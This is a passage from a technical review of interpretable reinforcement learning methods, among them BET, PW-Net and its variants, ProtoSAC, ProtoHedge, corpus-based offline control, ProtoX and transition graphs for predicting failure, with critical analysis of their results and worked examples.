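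The marine battle has no official grade because it is not among the 14. But Samvelyan and colleagues call battles between equal armies of a single unit type the most straightforward kind, because the team mainly has to concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) grades a larger version, with eight marines on each side, as easy. BET's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would do in battles that are difficult for the agents themselves.

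Liu and colleagues also claim to be the first to interpret a complex, well-trained StarCraft II policy with a fully transparent model. Four months earlier, three of them had already fitted decision trees to agents in the same two battles and in the one with eight marines a side (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023, *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*).

FIPE trains students in rounds, as DAgger does, with a mixture of teacher and student playing the game. It subtracts a penalty from the student's return when the student's choices differ from the teacher's, and keeps a new student only if this combined score improves. In the three-marine battle, a tree trained this way won 87.7% of games and made the same choice as its teacher in 89.3% of decisions. A nearest-neighbour student won 94.4% of games and matched its teacher in 92.3% of decisions.

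BET won 88.2% in the same battle, but the later BET paper does not include FIPE among its baselines. The two papers' tests differed, so a direct comparison is uncertain. However, DAgger and VIPER won 77.2% and 77.8% in the FIPE tests and 75.7% and 77.2% in the BET tests, which suggests that the conditions were similar. BET may therefore not have been the best readable student for this battle even when it appeared.

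The original StarCraft challenge also has relatively low randomness, as *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) points out. Test games therefore tend to resemble the recorded ones, which helps any student that compares new states with old ones. *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a successor with more complex and uncertain battles, which would better test whether BET can recognise states that its records don't cover.

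### What the researchers read from the Bones

Liu and colleagues checked that Bones represent their groups sensibly. They used Moons, the toy data set in which they had found the error-prone areas near the decision boundaries, and generated three classes of 100 points each. They then plotted the Bones inside each class, with the error-prone areas in red.

The picture makes the method easy to understand, but it is weak evidence that the score predicts errors. A score based on closeness to class centres tends to be high near the borders whether or not the model makes mistakes there. Liu and colleagues did not count the misclassified points inside and outside the red areas. Moons also has no agent, rewards or consequences, so it can't show whether a red area is dangerous.

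Their case study of the Stalker battle is closer to BET's intended use. They looked at snapshots of the Bones and the times when those states occurred, and described the agent's behaviour in three rules. When the Stalkers cannot see the enemy, they move forward. When they see it, they surround it and attack. When one Stalker's health is low, it hits and runs so that the other can take some of the damage.

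These rules are useful, but the researchers supplied much of the meaning. A unit in this battle can only move in one of four directions, attack, stop, or do nothing if it is dead. Each Bone stands for a single action, whereas "hit and run" is a pattern of attacks and moves over several steps. Another person looking at the same Bones might divide the behaviour differently, and Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone else to interpret them.

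Liu and colleagues also plotted how the error-prone estimate changed during some games. Going ahead was the clearest decision, followed by surrounding the enemy. Attack was hard to tell from hit and run, which they consider consistent with human judgement, since a player would also have to decide when a damaged Stalker should retreat. But a plausible explanation can still be wrong, as Atrey and colleagues found when they tested popular interpretations of saliency maps.

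The confusion may also arise because BET has no memory. It learns from separate state–action pairs, whereas each unit's network in Samvelyan and colleagues' version of QMIX has a memory of the unit's earlier observations and actions. A unit's own observations also don't include how long it must wait before it can fire again, though the network might infer this from the unit having just fired.

If the agent used its memory in this way, it could attack in one state and retreat in another that gave BET the same input. BET would then label the decision ambiguous even though the agent followed a clear rule. Samvelyan and colleagues found that memory made no difference in one easy battle but was crucial in a harder one, where Stalkers had to keep retreating from their enemies while shooting at them. A developer could test this explanation by adding the last few observations to each recorded state.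 If the ambiguity disappeared, it would have come from missing information rather than an unsettled policy.

Liu and colleagues also use the Bones to estimate how small a change in a state would alter the decision. They treat each Bone as an anchor for one kind of behaviour and shift the state until BET makes a different choice. They give no formula, but the simplest case is easy to work out. With one Bone for each of two actions and straight-line distances, the smallest sufficient shift is

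$$\delta = \frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{2D},$$

where $d_1$ is the distance to the chosen action's Bone, $d_2$ is the distance to the other Bone, and $D$ is the distance between the two Bones.

Suppose the delivery robot's tree has a keep Bone at (0.8, 0.4) and a brake Bone at (0.25, 0.75). For the state (0.6, 0.5), $d_1^2$ is 0.05, $d_2^2$ is 0.185 and $D$ is 0.65, so $\delta$ is about 0.10. If the robot's sensors can be wrong by that much, a sensor error alone could change the student's decision.

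However, the calculation applies to the student's decision boundary, and the teacher's may be different. The shifted state may also be impossible in the game. Liu and colleagues show one example, in which an attack decision changes to other strategies, but do not report how often such changes would also alter the teacher's choice.

### Copying errors and acting errors

A student makes a *copying error* when it chooses a different action from its teacher. The teacher makes an *acting error* when it chooses an action that is clearly worse than an available alternative. Liu and colleagues write that BET reveals the states where the agent may make mistakes, meaning acting errors. But BET learns only which actions the teacher took, so its score relates more directly to copying errors.

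The StarCraft agent might always keep attacking with a Stalker that was about to die, just as the vacuum cleaner always drove off the top step. BET would give those states a low score, and the student would copy the mistake perfectly. If the agent instead wavered between two equally good routes around the enemy, this would lead to copying errors but no acting errors.

The two kinds of error may still occur together. A teacher might be inconsistent in a state because it has not learned what to do there. BET's central hypothesis depends on such a connection, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

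In the Stalker battle, BET lost 6.0% of its games and the teacher lost 4.7%, so a perfect copy of the teacher would still have lost nearly four-fifths as many games as BET did. Some of these losses may be bad luck, because the enemy's behaviour and the waiting time between shots vary from game to game, but the rest must come from the agent's decisions. In the marine battle, BET lost 11.8% and the teacher lost 5.8%, so imperfect copying roughly doubled the losses.

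Liu and colleagues measured overall copying errors in 100 tests of 1,000 decisions each, and BET had the highest average fidelity in every task. This supports the claim that BET was the best imitator among the models they compared, subject to the doubts about the baselines. But the average does not show where BET still disagreed with the agent or how much harm those disagreements did.

The FIPE experiments show that a student's average agreement with its teacher can reveal little about the consequences of its mistakes. In the battle with eight marines a side, Liu and colleagues found that VIPER's student agreed with the teacher in 76.5% of decisions but won 0.7% of its games. Another student, a support vector machine, which separates actions by fitting boundaries between them, agreed in 76.9% of decisions and won 78.8% of its games.

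BET's risk score has not had an equivalent test. Liu and colleagues do not report whether copying errors are more common in high-scoring states than in low-scoring ones, although checking this would require only runs kept out of training. They also do not report whether acting errors are more common in high-scoring states, which would be harder to check because someone would have to establish which actions were better. They did not test whether people who see the Bones and the scores become better at predicting the agent's mistakes.

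They acknowledge some of these limits. BET needs many recorded games, which may be impractical where running the agent is costly or dangerous, so they propose to work on learning from small samples. They also write that BET falls short in extracting the high-level intentions behind a strategy. They say they have not examined in depth the error-prone states that point to flaws in the agent, and they plan to investigate those states and train the agent further in them.

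## Building prototypes into the policy

BET imitates an agent from outside, so its Bones describe the imitation, and the agent may choose its actions for different reasons. A designer with access to the agent's network can build stored examples into it, so that the agent must compare the current state with them before choosing an action. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) did this with the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*.

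### How PW-Net turns resemblance into an action

In Car Racing, a common test for PW-Net, the agent receives a picture of the track and sets continuous values for steering (from −1 for full left to +1 for full right), acceleration and braking. It earns reward for getting round the track quickly without leaving the road.

The teacher is an ordinary network that has already learned the task. Its encoder $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns each picture into a list of numbers $z$, and its last layer calculates each control as a weighted sum of those numbers. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer. A person chooses a few recorded pictures as prototypes for each control, such as a clear left bend and a clear right bend for steering.

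For prototype $j$ of control $i$, a linear layer called a *projection* converts $z$ into a new list, $z_{i,j}$. PW-Net then compares this list with $p_{i,j}$, the numbers that represent the prototype:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{i,j} = \log\!\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right), \qquad d^2 = \lVert z_{i,j}-p_{i,j}\rVert^2.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the two match exactly. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.01 at 100. The control is a weighted sum of the similarities:

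$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}.$$

A person also sets the weights $W'$, so the designer decides in advance which way each prototype pushes the control. Suppose the right-hand bend has a weight of +0.3 and the left-hand bend −0.3. If the current picture is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the first and 1 from the second, the similarities are 2.40 and 0.69, and the sum is

$$0.3\times 2.40 - 0.3\times 0.69 \approx 0.51.$$

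The tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1, turns this into 0.47, so the car steers slightly less than halfway to full right. A reader can see that the right-hand prototype contributed +0.72 to the sum and the left-hand one −0.21.

Training adjusts only the projections to bring PW-Net's actions close to the teacher's in the recorded states. For continuous controls, it reduces the mean squared difference between the two sets of actions.

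The sum can be near zero for two reasons. If the picture is at a squared distance of 0.1 from both prototypes, their effects cancel. If it is at a squared distance of 100 from both, it resembles neither. The car drives straight on in both cases, but the total similarity is 4.8 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so it can be used to distinguish the cases, much as the similarity totals are in BET.

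A low total is a useful warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the state is familiar. The imitation loss trains the model to choose correct actions in recorded states, not to place unfamiliar pictures far from the prototypes. A picture from a type of road the car has never driven on could therefore still closely match a prototype.

Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performs no worse than the networks it wraps, and that in a user study it helped people judge when to trust the agent. Later comparisons broadly support the performance claim, with a small exception in Pong.

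### Choosing the examples

A person can easily pick a picture of a left-hand bend as a prototype, but picking a typical state for a simulated human body with 17 controls is much harder, because each state is a long list of joint positions and speeds. Two groups of researchers have tried to remove the need for hand-picked prototypes.

In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco let the network learn the prototypes. Their Shared-PW-Net has one projection for the whole network and a common pool of prototypes. Each action has several slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot, so two actions can share a prototype.

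Gradient training can't handle an abrupt choice of one prototype over another, so each slot starts with a blend and gradually settles on a single one. The Gumbel-softmax formula produces this blend by dividing each prototype's score by a temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into shares. Ignoring the random noise the formula also adds, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give shares of 39%, 32% and 29% at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, and at 0.001, the final temperature Borzillo and colleagues use, the first prototype gets 100%. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same action.

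The program runs k-means on each action's recorded states to find starting points for the prototypes, as BET does to find its Bones. For continuous controls, a state counts towards a control if the teacher used that control more strongly than average. After the first ten rounds of training, the program replaces each prototype every second round with the encoded version of the nearest recorded state. Without this step, a learned prototype would be a list of numbers with no picture to show the reader.

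Borzillo and colleagues tested each model over 30 runs with each of 15 random seeds, on Car Racing and Atari Pong. They also tested two versions of PW-Net with trainable prototypes and weights and a single projection shared by all the prototypes.

| Model | Car Racing, reward | Car Racing, squared difference from teacher | Pong, reward | Pong, teacher's action matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 218.4 | – | 11.9 | – |
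| PW-Net, prototypes chosen by hand | 218.6 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.4 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 88.1% |
| Trainable PW-Net, real states substituted at the end | 112.1 | 343.80 | 8.9 | 84.8% |
| Trainable PW-Net, real states substituted during training | 112.0 | 2.88 | 10.0 | 81.7% |

Shared-PW-Net earned about as much reward as the original network in Car Racing, but it copied that network less closely than the hand-picked version did. Its mean squared difference of 0.44 means a typical difference of about 0.66, which would be a large change in steering. Such differences may have little effect on reward in Car Racing, or they may be in the acceleration and brakes. Either way, the hand-picked version is better for learning how the original network drives, because its error was about a seventh as large.

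In Pong, where the reward is the margin of points over the opponent, the hand-picked version earned about a tenth less reward than its teacher. It matched 88.9% of the teacher's actions, but this understates how similarly they played. The game has six actions for a paddle that can only move up, move down or stay still, so some mismatched actions have the same effect.

In March 2026, Vamshi and Yang separated the search for prototypes from policy training in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They train a small network on the teacher's encoded states until states with the same action lie close together. Each action has a learnable point called a *proxy*, which attracts that action's states and repels the others. After training, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes that action's only prototype, and an ordinary PW-Net learns its projections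 with these prototypes fixed.

A second training goal preserves the shape of the data. If the encoded states lie on a curved surface, two states can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like two points on facing sides of a folded sheet of paper. The program therefore fits small flat patches to neighbouring states and measures two distances for each pair: how far one state lies off the other's patch, $o$, and how far it lies along it, $p$. The similarity in one direction is

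$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}},$$

and the program averages the two directions. With $N_\alpha = 4$ and $N_\beta = 0.5$, values from their experiments, a state one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, while a state one unit off it has a similarity of 0.06. Training then tries to place the first pair 0.6 units apart and the second pair 1.9.

The signs in the printed formula for the proxies are reversed. Its first term falls as a state moves away from its own action's proxy, so minimising it would push states away from their proxies instead of drawing them closer. Vamshi and Yang probably adapted a formula for similarities, replacing the similarity with a distance without changing the sign. Their results suggest that their program works as they describe, but anyone who rebuilds it from the paper will need to correct the formula.

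Continuous controls need an extra step because the method sorts states by action. It puts each state in the group for the control the teacher used most strongly. In Car Racing, left and right are separate groups. For the simulated body, the program ignores the direction of each control, so states where a joint bends and states where it straightens can end up in the same group, and a single prototype then has to represent both.

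Vamshi and Yang report scores in six tasks. The ones not yet described are Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot; Humanoid Standup, in which the simulated body has to get up from the floor; and Acrobot, a jointed arm that has to swing upwards.

| Task | Teacher | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes | k-means centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 | −1.56 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 | −105.68 |
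| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | not reported |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 | −19.47 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 | −423.41 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 | not reported |

Automatic prototypes did not lower the agent's scores in these tasks. Outside Pong, the scores were also close to those with PW-Net's own prototypes. In Humanoid Standup, for example, the gap of 132 points is far smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 800 on each score. The four-point gain in Pong is more substantial, but Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's Pong score from earlier work because they could not reproduce its hand-picked prototypes. The two Pong scores therefore do not come from one controlled test, although Vamshi and Yang describe the comparison as controlled.

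The results for k-means are puzzling. For Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, nobody had chosen prototypes for PW-Net, so Vamshi and Yang used the average of each action's states, and PW-Net matched the teacher. Yet they leave out k-means in the same two tasks because, they say, it failed to produce a meaningful policy. With one centre per action, k-means would give exactly those averages, so the k-means baseline must have differed in some way, perhaps in the number of centres. Until someone explains the difference, its failures on other tasks are poor evidence against using cluster centres as prototypes.

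Similar rewards are also weak evidence of whether the prototypes are good explanations. Vamshi and Yang asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each Car Racing prototype represented its action. People rated the automatic prototypes as highly as the hand-picked ones for acceleration and slightly lower for the other actions.

They also showed 20 driving scenes to two groups of 25 people and asked whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the automatic prototypes and the other received no explanation. The car succeeded in all ten ordinary scenes, which both groups judged about equally well. It failed in all ten altered scenes, which had new road types and red obstacles, and the group with prototypes rated it as less safe in these scenes than the other group did. This is encouraging, but a person who distrusted every strange-looking road would have done very well, so the study can't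 show that prototypes help people tell a dangerous strange road from a harmless one.

### Prototypes that learn from reward

PW-Net and its successors need a trained teacher. *This State Looks Like That* (ICML 2026) instead builds prototypes into *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC), a standard method for training agents with continuous actions from reward alone. SAC trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, together with a *critic*, which estimates their values. In the new version, ProtoSAC, the actor consists of prototypes from the start, so there is no earlier network for it to misrepresent.

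Each prototype represents a cluster of states and carries its own Gaussian distribution of actions, a bell curve with an average action $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. The actor mixes these distributions according to how closely the current state resembles each prototype. In its usual form, such a mixture is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

where the weights $w_k(s)$ come from the similarities and add up to 1. A reader can follow a decision by looking at the prototypes with the largest weights and the actions attached to them.

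ProtoSAC matched ordinary SAC's performance on eight control tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. As with Akrour and colleagues' stored examples, the comparison matters most when there are few enough prototypes for a reader to inspect.

The spread of actions is easy to mistake for a measure of risk. For a mixture with a single continuous action, the variance has two parts:

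$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s) = \sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average action. The first part is the spread within the prototypes, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and resembles two prototypes equally. One steers left at −0.5 and the other right at +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first part is 0.01 and the second 0.25, so almost all the variance comes from the choice between left and right. This is decision ambiguity for continuous actions. It is harmless if the car commits to one side, but the average action is 0, which is straight into the obstacle. Researchers often run a trained SAC agent on its average action, so a designer should check how the agent acts in such cases.

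The spread within a prototype has another source. SAC rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(r_t + \lambda\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent therefore acts more randomly wherever randomness costs little. If the value of an action falls by $\tfrac12 c\,(a-a^*)^2$ as it moves away from the best action $a^*$, the ideal policy is a bell curve with variance $\lambda/c$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a demanding state with $c = 10$ gets a standard deviation of 0.1, and a forgiving one with $c = 0.4$ gets 0.5.

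A narrow spread thus indicates that precision matters, as for a robot on a narrow bridge. A wide spread may mean that the robot is in an open field where any direction will do, or that it has already fallen off the bridge and nothing it does will help. Huang and colleagues' entropy measure of critical states relies on the same effect. The spread is closer to a measure of how much the choice matters than to a probability of failure, and it depends on the critic's estimates being right. It also differs from the spread of returns, since an agent can choose its action precisely and still face uncertain returns.

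*ProtoHedge* (Faloughi, Guo and Luk, 2025) applies prototypes to finance and trains them directly on a measure of risk. A bank that has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, loses money if the share rises. The bank can *hedge*, or offset, that loss by holding some of the shares. The *ProtoHedge* agent learns to decide how many shares to trade at each of 20 steps.

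Their program clusters simulated market states and keeps one real state from each cluster as a prototype. These prototypes stay fixed, and training adjusts only the trade attached to each one. The agent's trade is a weighted average of those trades, with weights

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x-p_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert x-p_j\rVert^2)}.$$

If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the weights are 72%, 26% and 2%. If the prototypes' trades are +10, +2 and −20 shares, the agent buys the weighted average, about seven shares. In training, each prototype's trade changes in proportion to its weight, so markets that resemble the prototype affect its trade most.

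Faloughi and colleagues trained the agent on CVaR at 50%, the average result over the worst half of runs. They report that using prototypes reduced hedging performance by less than 0.40% relative to a comparable neural network. In a simplified market where the best hedge is known mathematically, the agent also learned to reproduce it. Both markets were simulated. They suggest that the agent might explain a large defensive trade by pointing to a "2008-style financial crisis", but it could only do that if it had prototypes from real crises.

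Training on CVaR makes the agent cautious, but it does not make the agent report how risky the present market is. The weights can also hide how unfamiliar a market is, because they depend only on the differences between the squared distances. A market at squared distances of 100.5, 101.5 and 104 gets the same weights of 72%, 26% and 2%, and the same trade, as the market above. An auditor would see a strong match to the first prototype in a market unlike any on record. Akrour and colleagues' formula avoids this through its default action. In ProtoHedge, the designer would need to display the distance to the nearest prototype alongside the weights.

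### Deciding from recorded outcomes

All these policies store what to do in a typical state. A doctor justifying a treatment would more naturally point to what happened to similar patients who received it. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller that learns only from past data and works from a record of decisions and their outcomes, called the decision corpus.

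A neural network first converts each recorded case, made up of the observation, the action and the history before it, into a list of numbers $b$. Training arranges these lists so that the expected result is a linear function of them. This means that if a new case is a weighted average of old ones, its expected result is the same weighted average of their results. To choose an action, the controller

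1. samples a number of candidate actions;
2. looks for a small group of recorded cases whose weighted average reproduces each candidate;
3. estimates the candidate's value from the results of those cases;
4. discards candidates that no weighted average reproduces closely enough, and takes the best of the rest.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is deciding whether to head for the dock. The controller might reconstruct this option as 60% of an outing that returned 4 and 40% of one that returned −1. Its estimated value is $0.6\times 4 + 0.4\times(-1) = 2$. The owner can look up both outings and see that one went badly, which the average alone would not show.

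The distance between a candidate and its best reconstruction is the *corpus residual*, $r$. Sun and colleagues show that using the reconstruction introduces an error of at most $\lVert l\rVert\, r$, where $\lVert l\rVert$ is the steepness of the linear function. If the steepness is 10 and the residual for docking is 0.02, the estimate of 2 is off by at most 0.2. If continuing to clean has an estimate of 6 but a residual of 0.9, the error could be as large as 9. With a residual limit of 0.1, the controller rejects cleaning and heads for the dock.

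This design reports unfamiliarity separately from expected results. It measures unfamiliarity for each action in a state, because a state can be familiar even though nobody has tried a particular action in it. The designer can replace the recorded returns with a risk-sensitive measure without changing the rest of the method.

The guarantee only limits the gap between two of the network's own value estimates, and both may be wrong if the network has learned poorly. The explanations can also get long. A reconstruction may use one more case than there are numbers in the list, so a list of 50 numbers could mean 51 past patients for a single decision. Sun and colleagues tested the controller on five simulated control tasks and a real healthcare dataset, and report high performance.

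### When the network's similarity is not a person's

In all these policies, "this state resembles that one" means that the network's representations of the two states are close together. Readers will usually also take it to mean that the states match in the features a person would notice, but neither the imitation loss nor the reward guarantees this.

In Car Racing, a prototype can easily mean one thing to the reader and another to the network. The indicators below the track include one for the position of the steering wheel, and a projection could learn to match pictures in which the wheel is already turned to the right. The reader would see a right-hand bend in both the prototype and the current picture and conclude that the car responds to the road. Choosing the prototypes by hand doesn't prevent this, because the projection still learns during training which features to match.

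*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this problem explicitly. It is a post hoc explainer that has its own encoder and learns only from recorded states and actions. The agent acts without it. In Super Mario, ProtoX explains a jump by listing the stored scenes most similar to the current one and how strongly each supports jumping.

Ragodos and colleagues distinguish visual similarity from *scenario similarity*, where two scenes require the same action for similar reasons even though they may look different. A gap in the ground looks nothing like a green pipe, but Mario has to jump over both. Two scenes can also look almost identical but require different actions, for example if Mario is one step from the edge in one and two steps away in the other.

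They first train the encoder on visual similarity. It learns to place a scene near others that occur within a short time of it and receive the same action, and further from scenes that receive a different action or occur much later. The encoder then stays fixed, and a linear layer $A$ on top adapts its output to the agent's choices. A penalty on

$$\lVert A^{\top}A - I\rVert^2$$

discourages this layer from changing distances. If the penalty were zero, the layer could only rotate or reflect the data, and the pipe would stay as far from the gap as the encoder placed it. A weak penalty would let the layer pull together any scenes that share an action, however different they look. Ragodos and colleagues chose a compromise under which ProtoX groups the pipe with the gap.

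That grouping makes sense to a person, but it comes from ProtoX's encoder. The agent has a different encoder and may jump over the two obstacles for unrelated reasons. PW-Net's explanations are more closely tied to the agent's decisions, because its comparisons use the encoder of the agent it wraps and determine the action. Unlike ProtoX, however, PW-Net has no training step that keeps its distances close to visual resemblance, so its matches are more likely to confuse the reader.

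Most of the evidence for this problem comes from image classifiers. PW-Net takes its similarity formula from one of them, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Researchers have found that prototype classifiers can give the right answer for a bad reason, when a prototype has learned a feature that merely tended to appear with the class in the training pictures. In a user study, people judged many learned prototypes to be of little use for understanding. Experiments have also shown that the network may not classify a prototype as a "1" even when it looks like a "1" to a person.

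Another fault is that some classifiers can highlight the wrong part of the picture as the match for the prototype. The error comes from the usual method of enlarging the network's internal map to fit the picture. PW-Net avoids this error because it compares whole states, but the reader has to guess which part of the scene mattered.

One response is to train for prototypes that make sense to people. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) describes an image classifier that learns to find meaningful parts of objects from pictures labelled only as a whole. Other researchers let users remove or alter bad prototypes, which works if the user can spot them. In Car Racing, a bad prototype could look like a good example of a bend. A developer could expose it by covering the indicators and checking whether the similarity to the prototype drops.

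The designer can also keep the comparison simple enough to check. ProtoHedge uses a single-layer encoder so that people can audit how it measures similarity between markets. This is practical because its inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as the share price, the current holding and the time left. Akrour and colleagues proposed that future policies either learn an interpretable distance or first extract a meaningful description of the state and then apply a simple distance to it. Camera images need the second approach, because no simple distance between pixels would match a person's judgement of which bends are similar.

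Kenny and eight co-authors (2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, which moves in that direction. It bases the decisions of a neural network that plans a car's driving on concepts that people understand, and the team ran it on a real self-driving car. With a concept such as "approaching a stopped vehicle", a passenger can read what the network is supposed to have recognised and doesn't have to work out what two pictures have in common. However, somebody usually has to define the concepts in advance and label examples of each one, whereas PW-Net needs only a handful of pictures.

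## Building models that predict failure

A prototype can show which stored case an action came from, but usually not how such cases turned out. To predict failure, a model needs data on state transitions and on which runs ended badly.

### A graph of recorded moves

Davoodi and Komeili's 2021 method needs only a log of moves from one state to the next and a definition of fatal failure. From these, a program builds a *transition graph*. It

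1. puts each logged state into the nearest existing node, provided that the node's representative state lies within a set radius;
2. starts a new node if there is none, with the current state as its representative;
3. draws an arrow from one node to another whenever the log contains a move between their states;
4. marks every node that contains a fatal state as risky;
5. marks every node whose arrows all lead to risky nodes, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

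Suppose the vacuum cleaner works in a house with stairs. Its log contains moves from the hallway to the landing and back, from the landing to the top step, and from the top step over the edge. The program marks the fall and then the top step, whose only arrow leads to the fall. The landing stays unmarked because the robot once turned back there. If it had never turned back, the program would have marked the landing too. A mark therefore means only that the log contains no way out, and one may still exist.

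A single lucky escape causes the opposite error, because the graph doesn't account for how often each move occurred. If the robot fell on 99 of 100 visits to the top step but once caught on the carpet and backed away, that one escape gives the top step an arrow to safety and removes its mark.

To explain the risk in the current state, the program finds the nearest node and collects every node within $n$ moves of it. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the risky nodes from the others by their features. A large positive weight on a feature means the risky nodes nearby tend to have higher values of it. Davoodi and Komeili add that such a weight helps only if the feature is "actionable", meaning the reader can imagine actions that would change it.

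A linear model can miss danger that lies on both sides. In the middle of a narrow bridge, moving left is as dangerous as moving right, so the best weight for sideways position is zero, and the explanation leaves out the one feature that matters. Davoodi and Komeili leave environments with several separate danger areas to future work.

They call their method post hoc because it applies to agents that are already trained. The graph describes the environment and contains no policy, so it can be used with any agent in that environment. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, used graphs to summarise what an agent does, whereas this graph records what has been possible. A node with one recorded exit therefore counts as safe even if the present agent never takes that exit.

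### How the radius and depth can mislead

In a continuous environment, no two states are exactly alike. If the radius is too small, the program merges almost nothing and each run becomes a separate chain of nodes. Every state in a run that crashed then leads only to that crash, so the program marks the whole run as risky, but it marks nothing in a successful run. It could treat the vacuum cleaner's starting position as risky in one run and safe in another because the robot stood a millimetre further left.

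If the radius is too large, the program merges states that need different treatment. One fatal state is enough to mark a whole node, so harmless positions near the stairs can be labelled risky. Merging can also hide danger. Suppose a node at the top step combines states in which the robot was standing still and then backed away with states in which it was moving too fast to stop and fell. The merged node has an arrow to safety, so even the states in which the robot couldn't stop look escapable.

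Dividing the number of logged states by the number of nodes gives a rough check on a graph. A ratio close to 1 suggests that most nodes describe a single moment in one run. Davoodi and Komeili's graphs had about four states per node for a two-legged walker, 100 for a moon landing and 1.6 for hospital patients.

The search depth $n$ causes similar problems. If it is too low, the explanation appears only just before a failure. If it is too high, the linear model includes states that have little to do with the present situation. Davoodi and Komeili found the results fairly sensitive to $n$, though the range of useful values was small and easy to search. Changing the radius had mostly gradual effects.

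### Walkers, landers and lava

For Bipedal Walker, Davoodi and Komeili logged about 600,000 moves during an agent's training. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and used a radius of 0.2, which produced a graph of about 150,000 nodes, about 900 of them risky.

In one state, the weights pointed to the angle and speed of the joint between the front leg and the body. Increasing either would tip the walker onto its face, which makes physical sense. But Davoodi and Komeili did not report changing the joint to see whether the walker fell.

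They also compared the agent at three stages of training. In runs that did not end in a fall, they counted the moves between the walker and the nearest risky node, up to a limit of six. The distances differed noticeably between the stages, which is useful because a count of falls would have been zero in all of those runs.

The weights stayed similar throughout one run of the least trained walker and suggested that it was prone to falling backwards. But some of the largest weights belonged to its laser distance readings, which Davoodi and Komeili did not show because they considered them irrelevant. Keeping only the weights that make sense gives a plausible explanation even if the model is wrong.

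For the moon landing, about 400,000 moves produced about 4,000 nodes, some 300 of them marked as risky. Only a crash counted as fatal, so an agent could fail its task by landing in the wrong place without being at risk by this definition. During one run, the craft was in danger of tilting too far to one side at first and too far to the other after its tilt changed, so an average over the whole run would have hidden both dangers.

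A small grid with walls and lava shows why the recorded moves matter. Davoodi and Komeili compared their graph with LIME, a widely used method that slightly changes the inputs to a prediction and fits a linear model to the results. To apply LIME, they moved the agent's position by up to three tiles at a time and labelled the positions in lava as risky. LIME's direction of risk at the start was to the right, where a wall blocked the agent.

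The graph, built from a million random moves, had 42 nodes. None within ten moves of the start was risky, so the graph showed no direction of risk. Davoodi and Komeili acknowledge that this is an extreme case. LIME also had no information about which moves were possible, so the comparison shows the value of that information more than a weakness in LIME's calculation.

### A score for intensive-care patients

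Davoodi and Komeili also tried the method on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each state had 47 measurements covering four hours. About 270,000 states became 170,000 nodes.

Two patients can reach the same state and only one of them die, so a yes-or-no mark is unsuitable. The program instead gives each node a starting score. This is 0 if nobody died there, and otherwise 0.5 plus half the share of the node's states in which the patient died. It then updates the scores 50 times:

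$$R_{i+1}(s) = 0.99\,R_i(s) + 0.01\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k V(s,k)\,R_i(k)^2}{\sum_k V(s,k)}},$$

where $V(s,k)$ is the number of recorded moves from node $s$ to node $k$. Each update shifts a node's score 1% of the way towards a kind of average of the scores that follow it.

The resulting score is not a probability of death, and it can rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose every state in a final node is a death, so that its score stays at 1. A node that always leads there reaches $1-0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$, and the node before that reaches only 0.09. By comparison, a node in which one patient in 100 dies and the other 99 move on to nodes with a score of 0 ends at $0.505 \times 0.605 \approx 0.31$. A patient eight hours from certain death would therefore score much lower (0.09) than one whose recorded chance of dying was 1% (0.31).

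In a plot of two patients, one had a visibly raised score before dying. This is weak evidence if the graph was built using that patient's record. With only 1.6 states per node, much of the increase could come from the effect of that same death on the score, spreading back along the patient's own chain of nodes.

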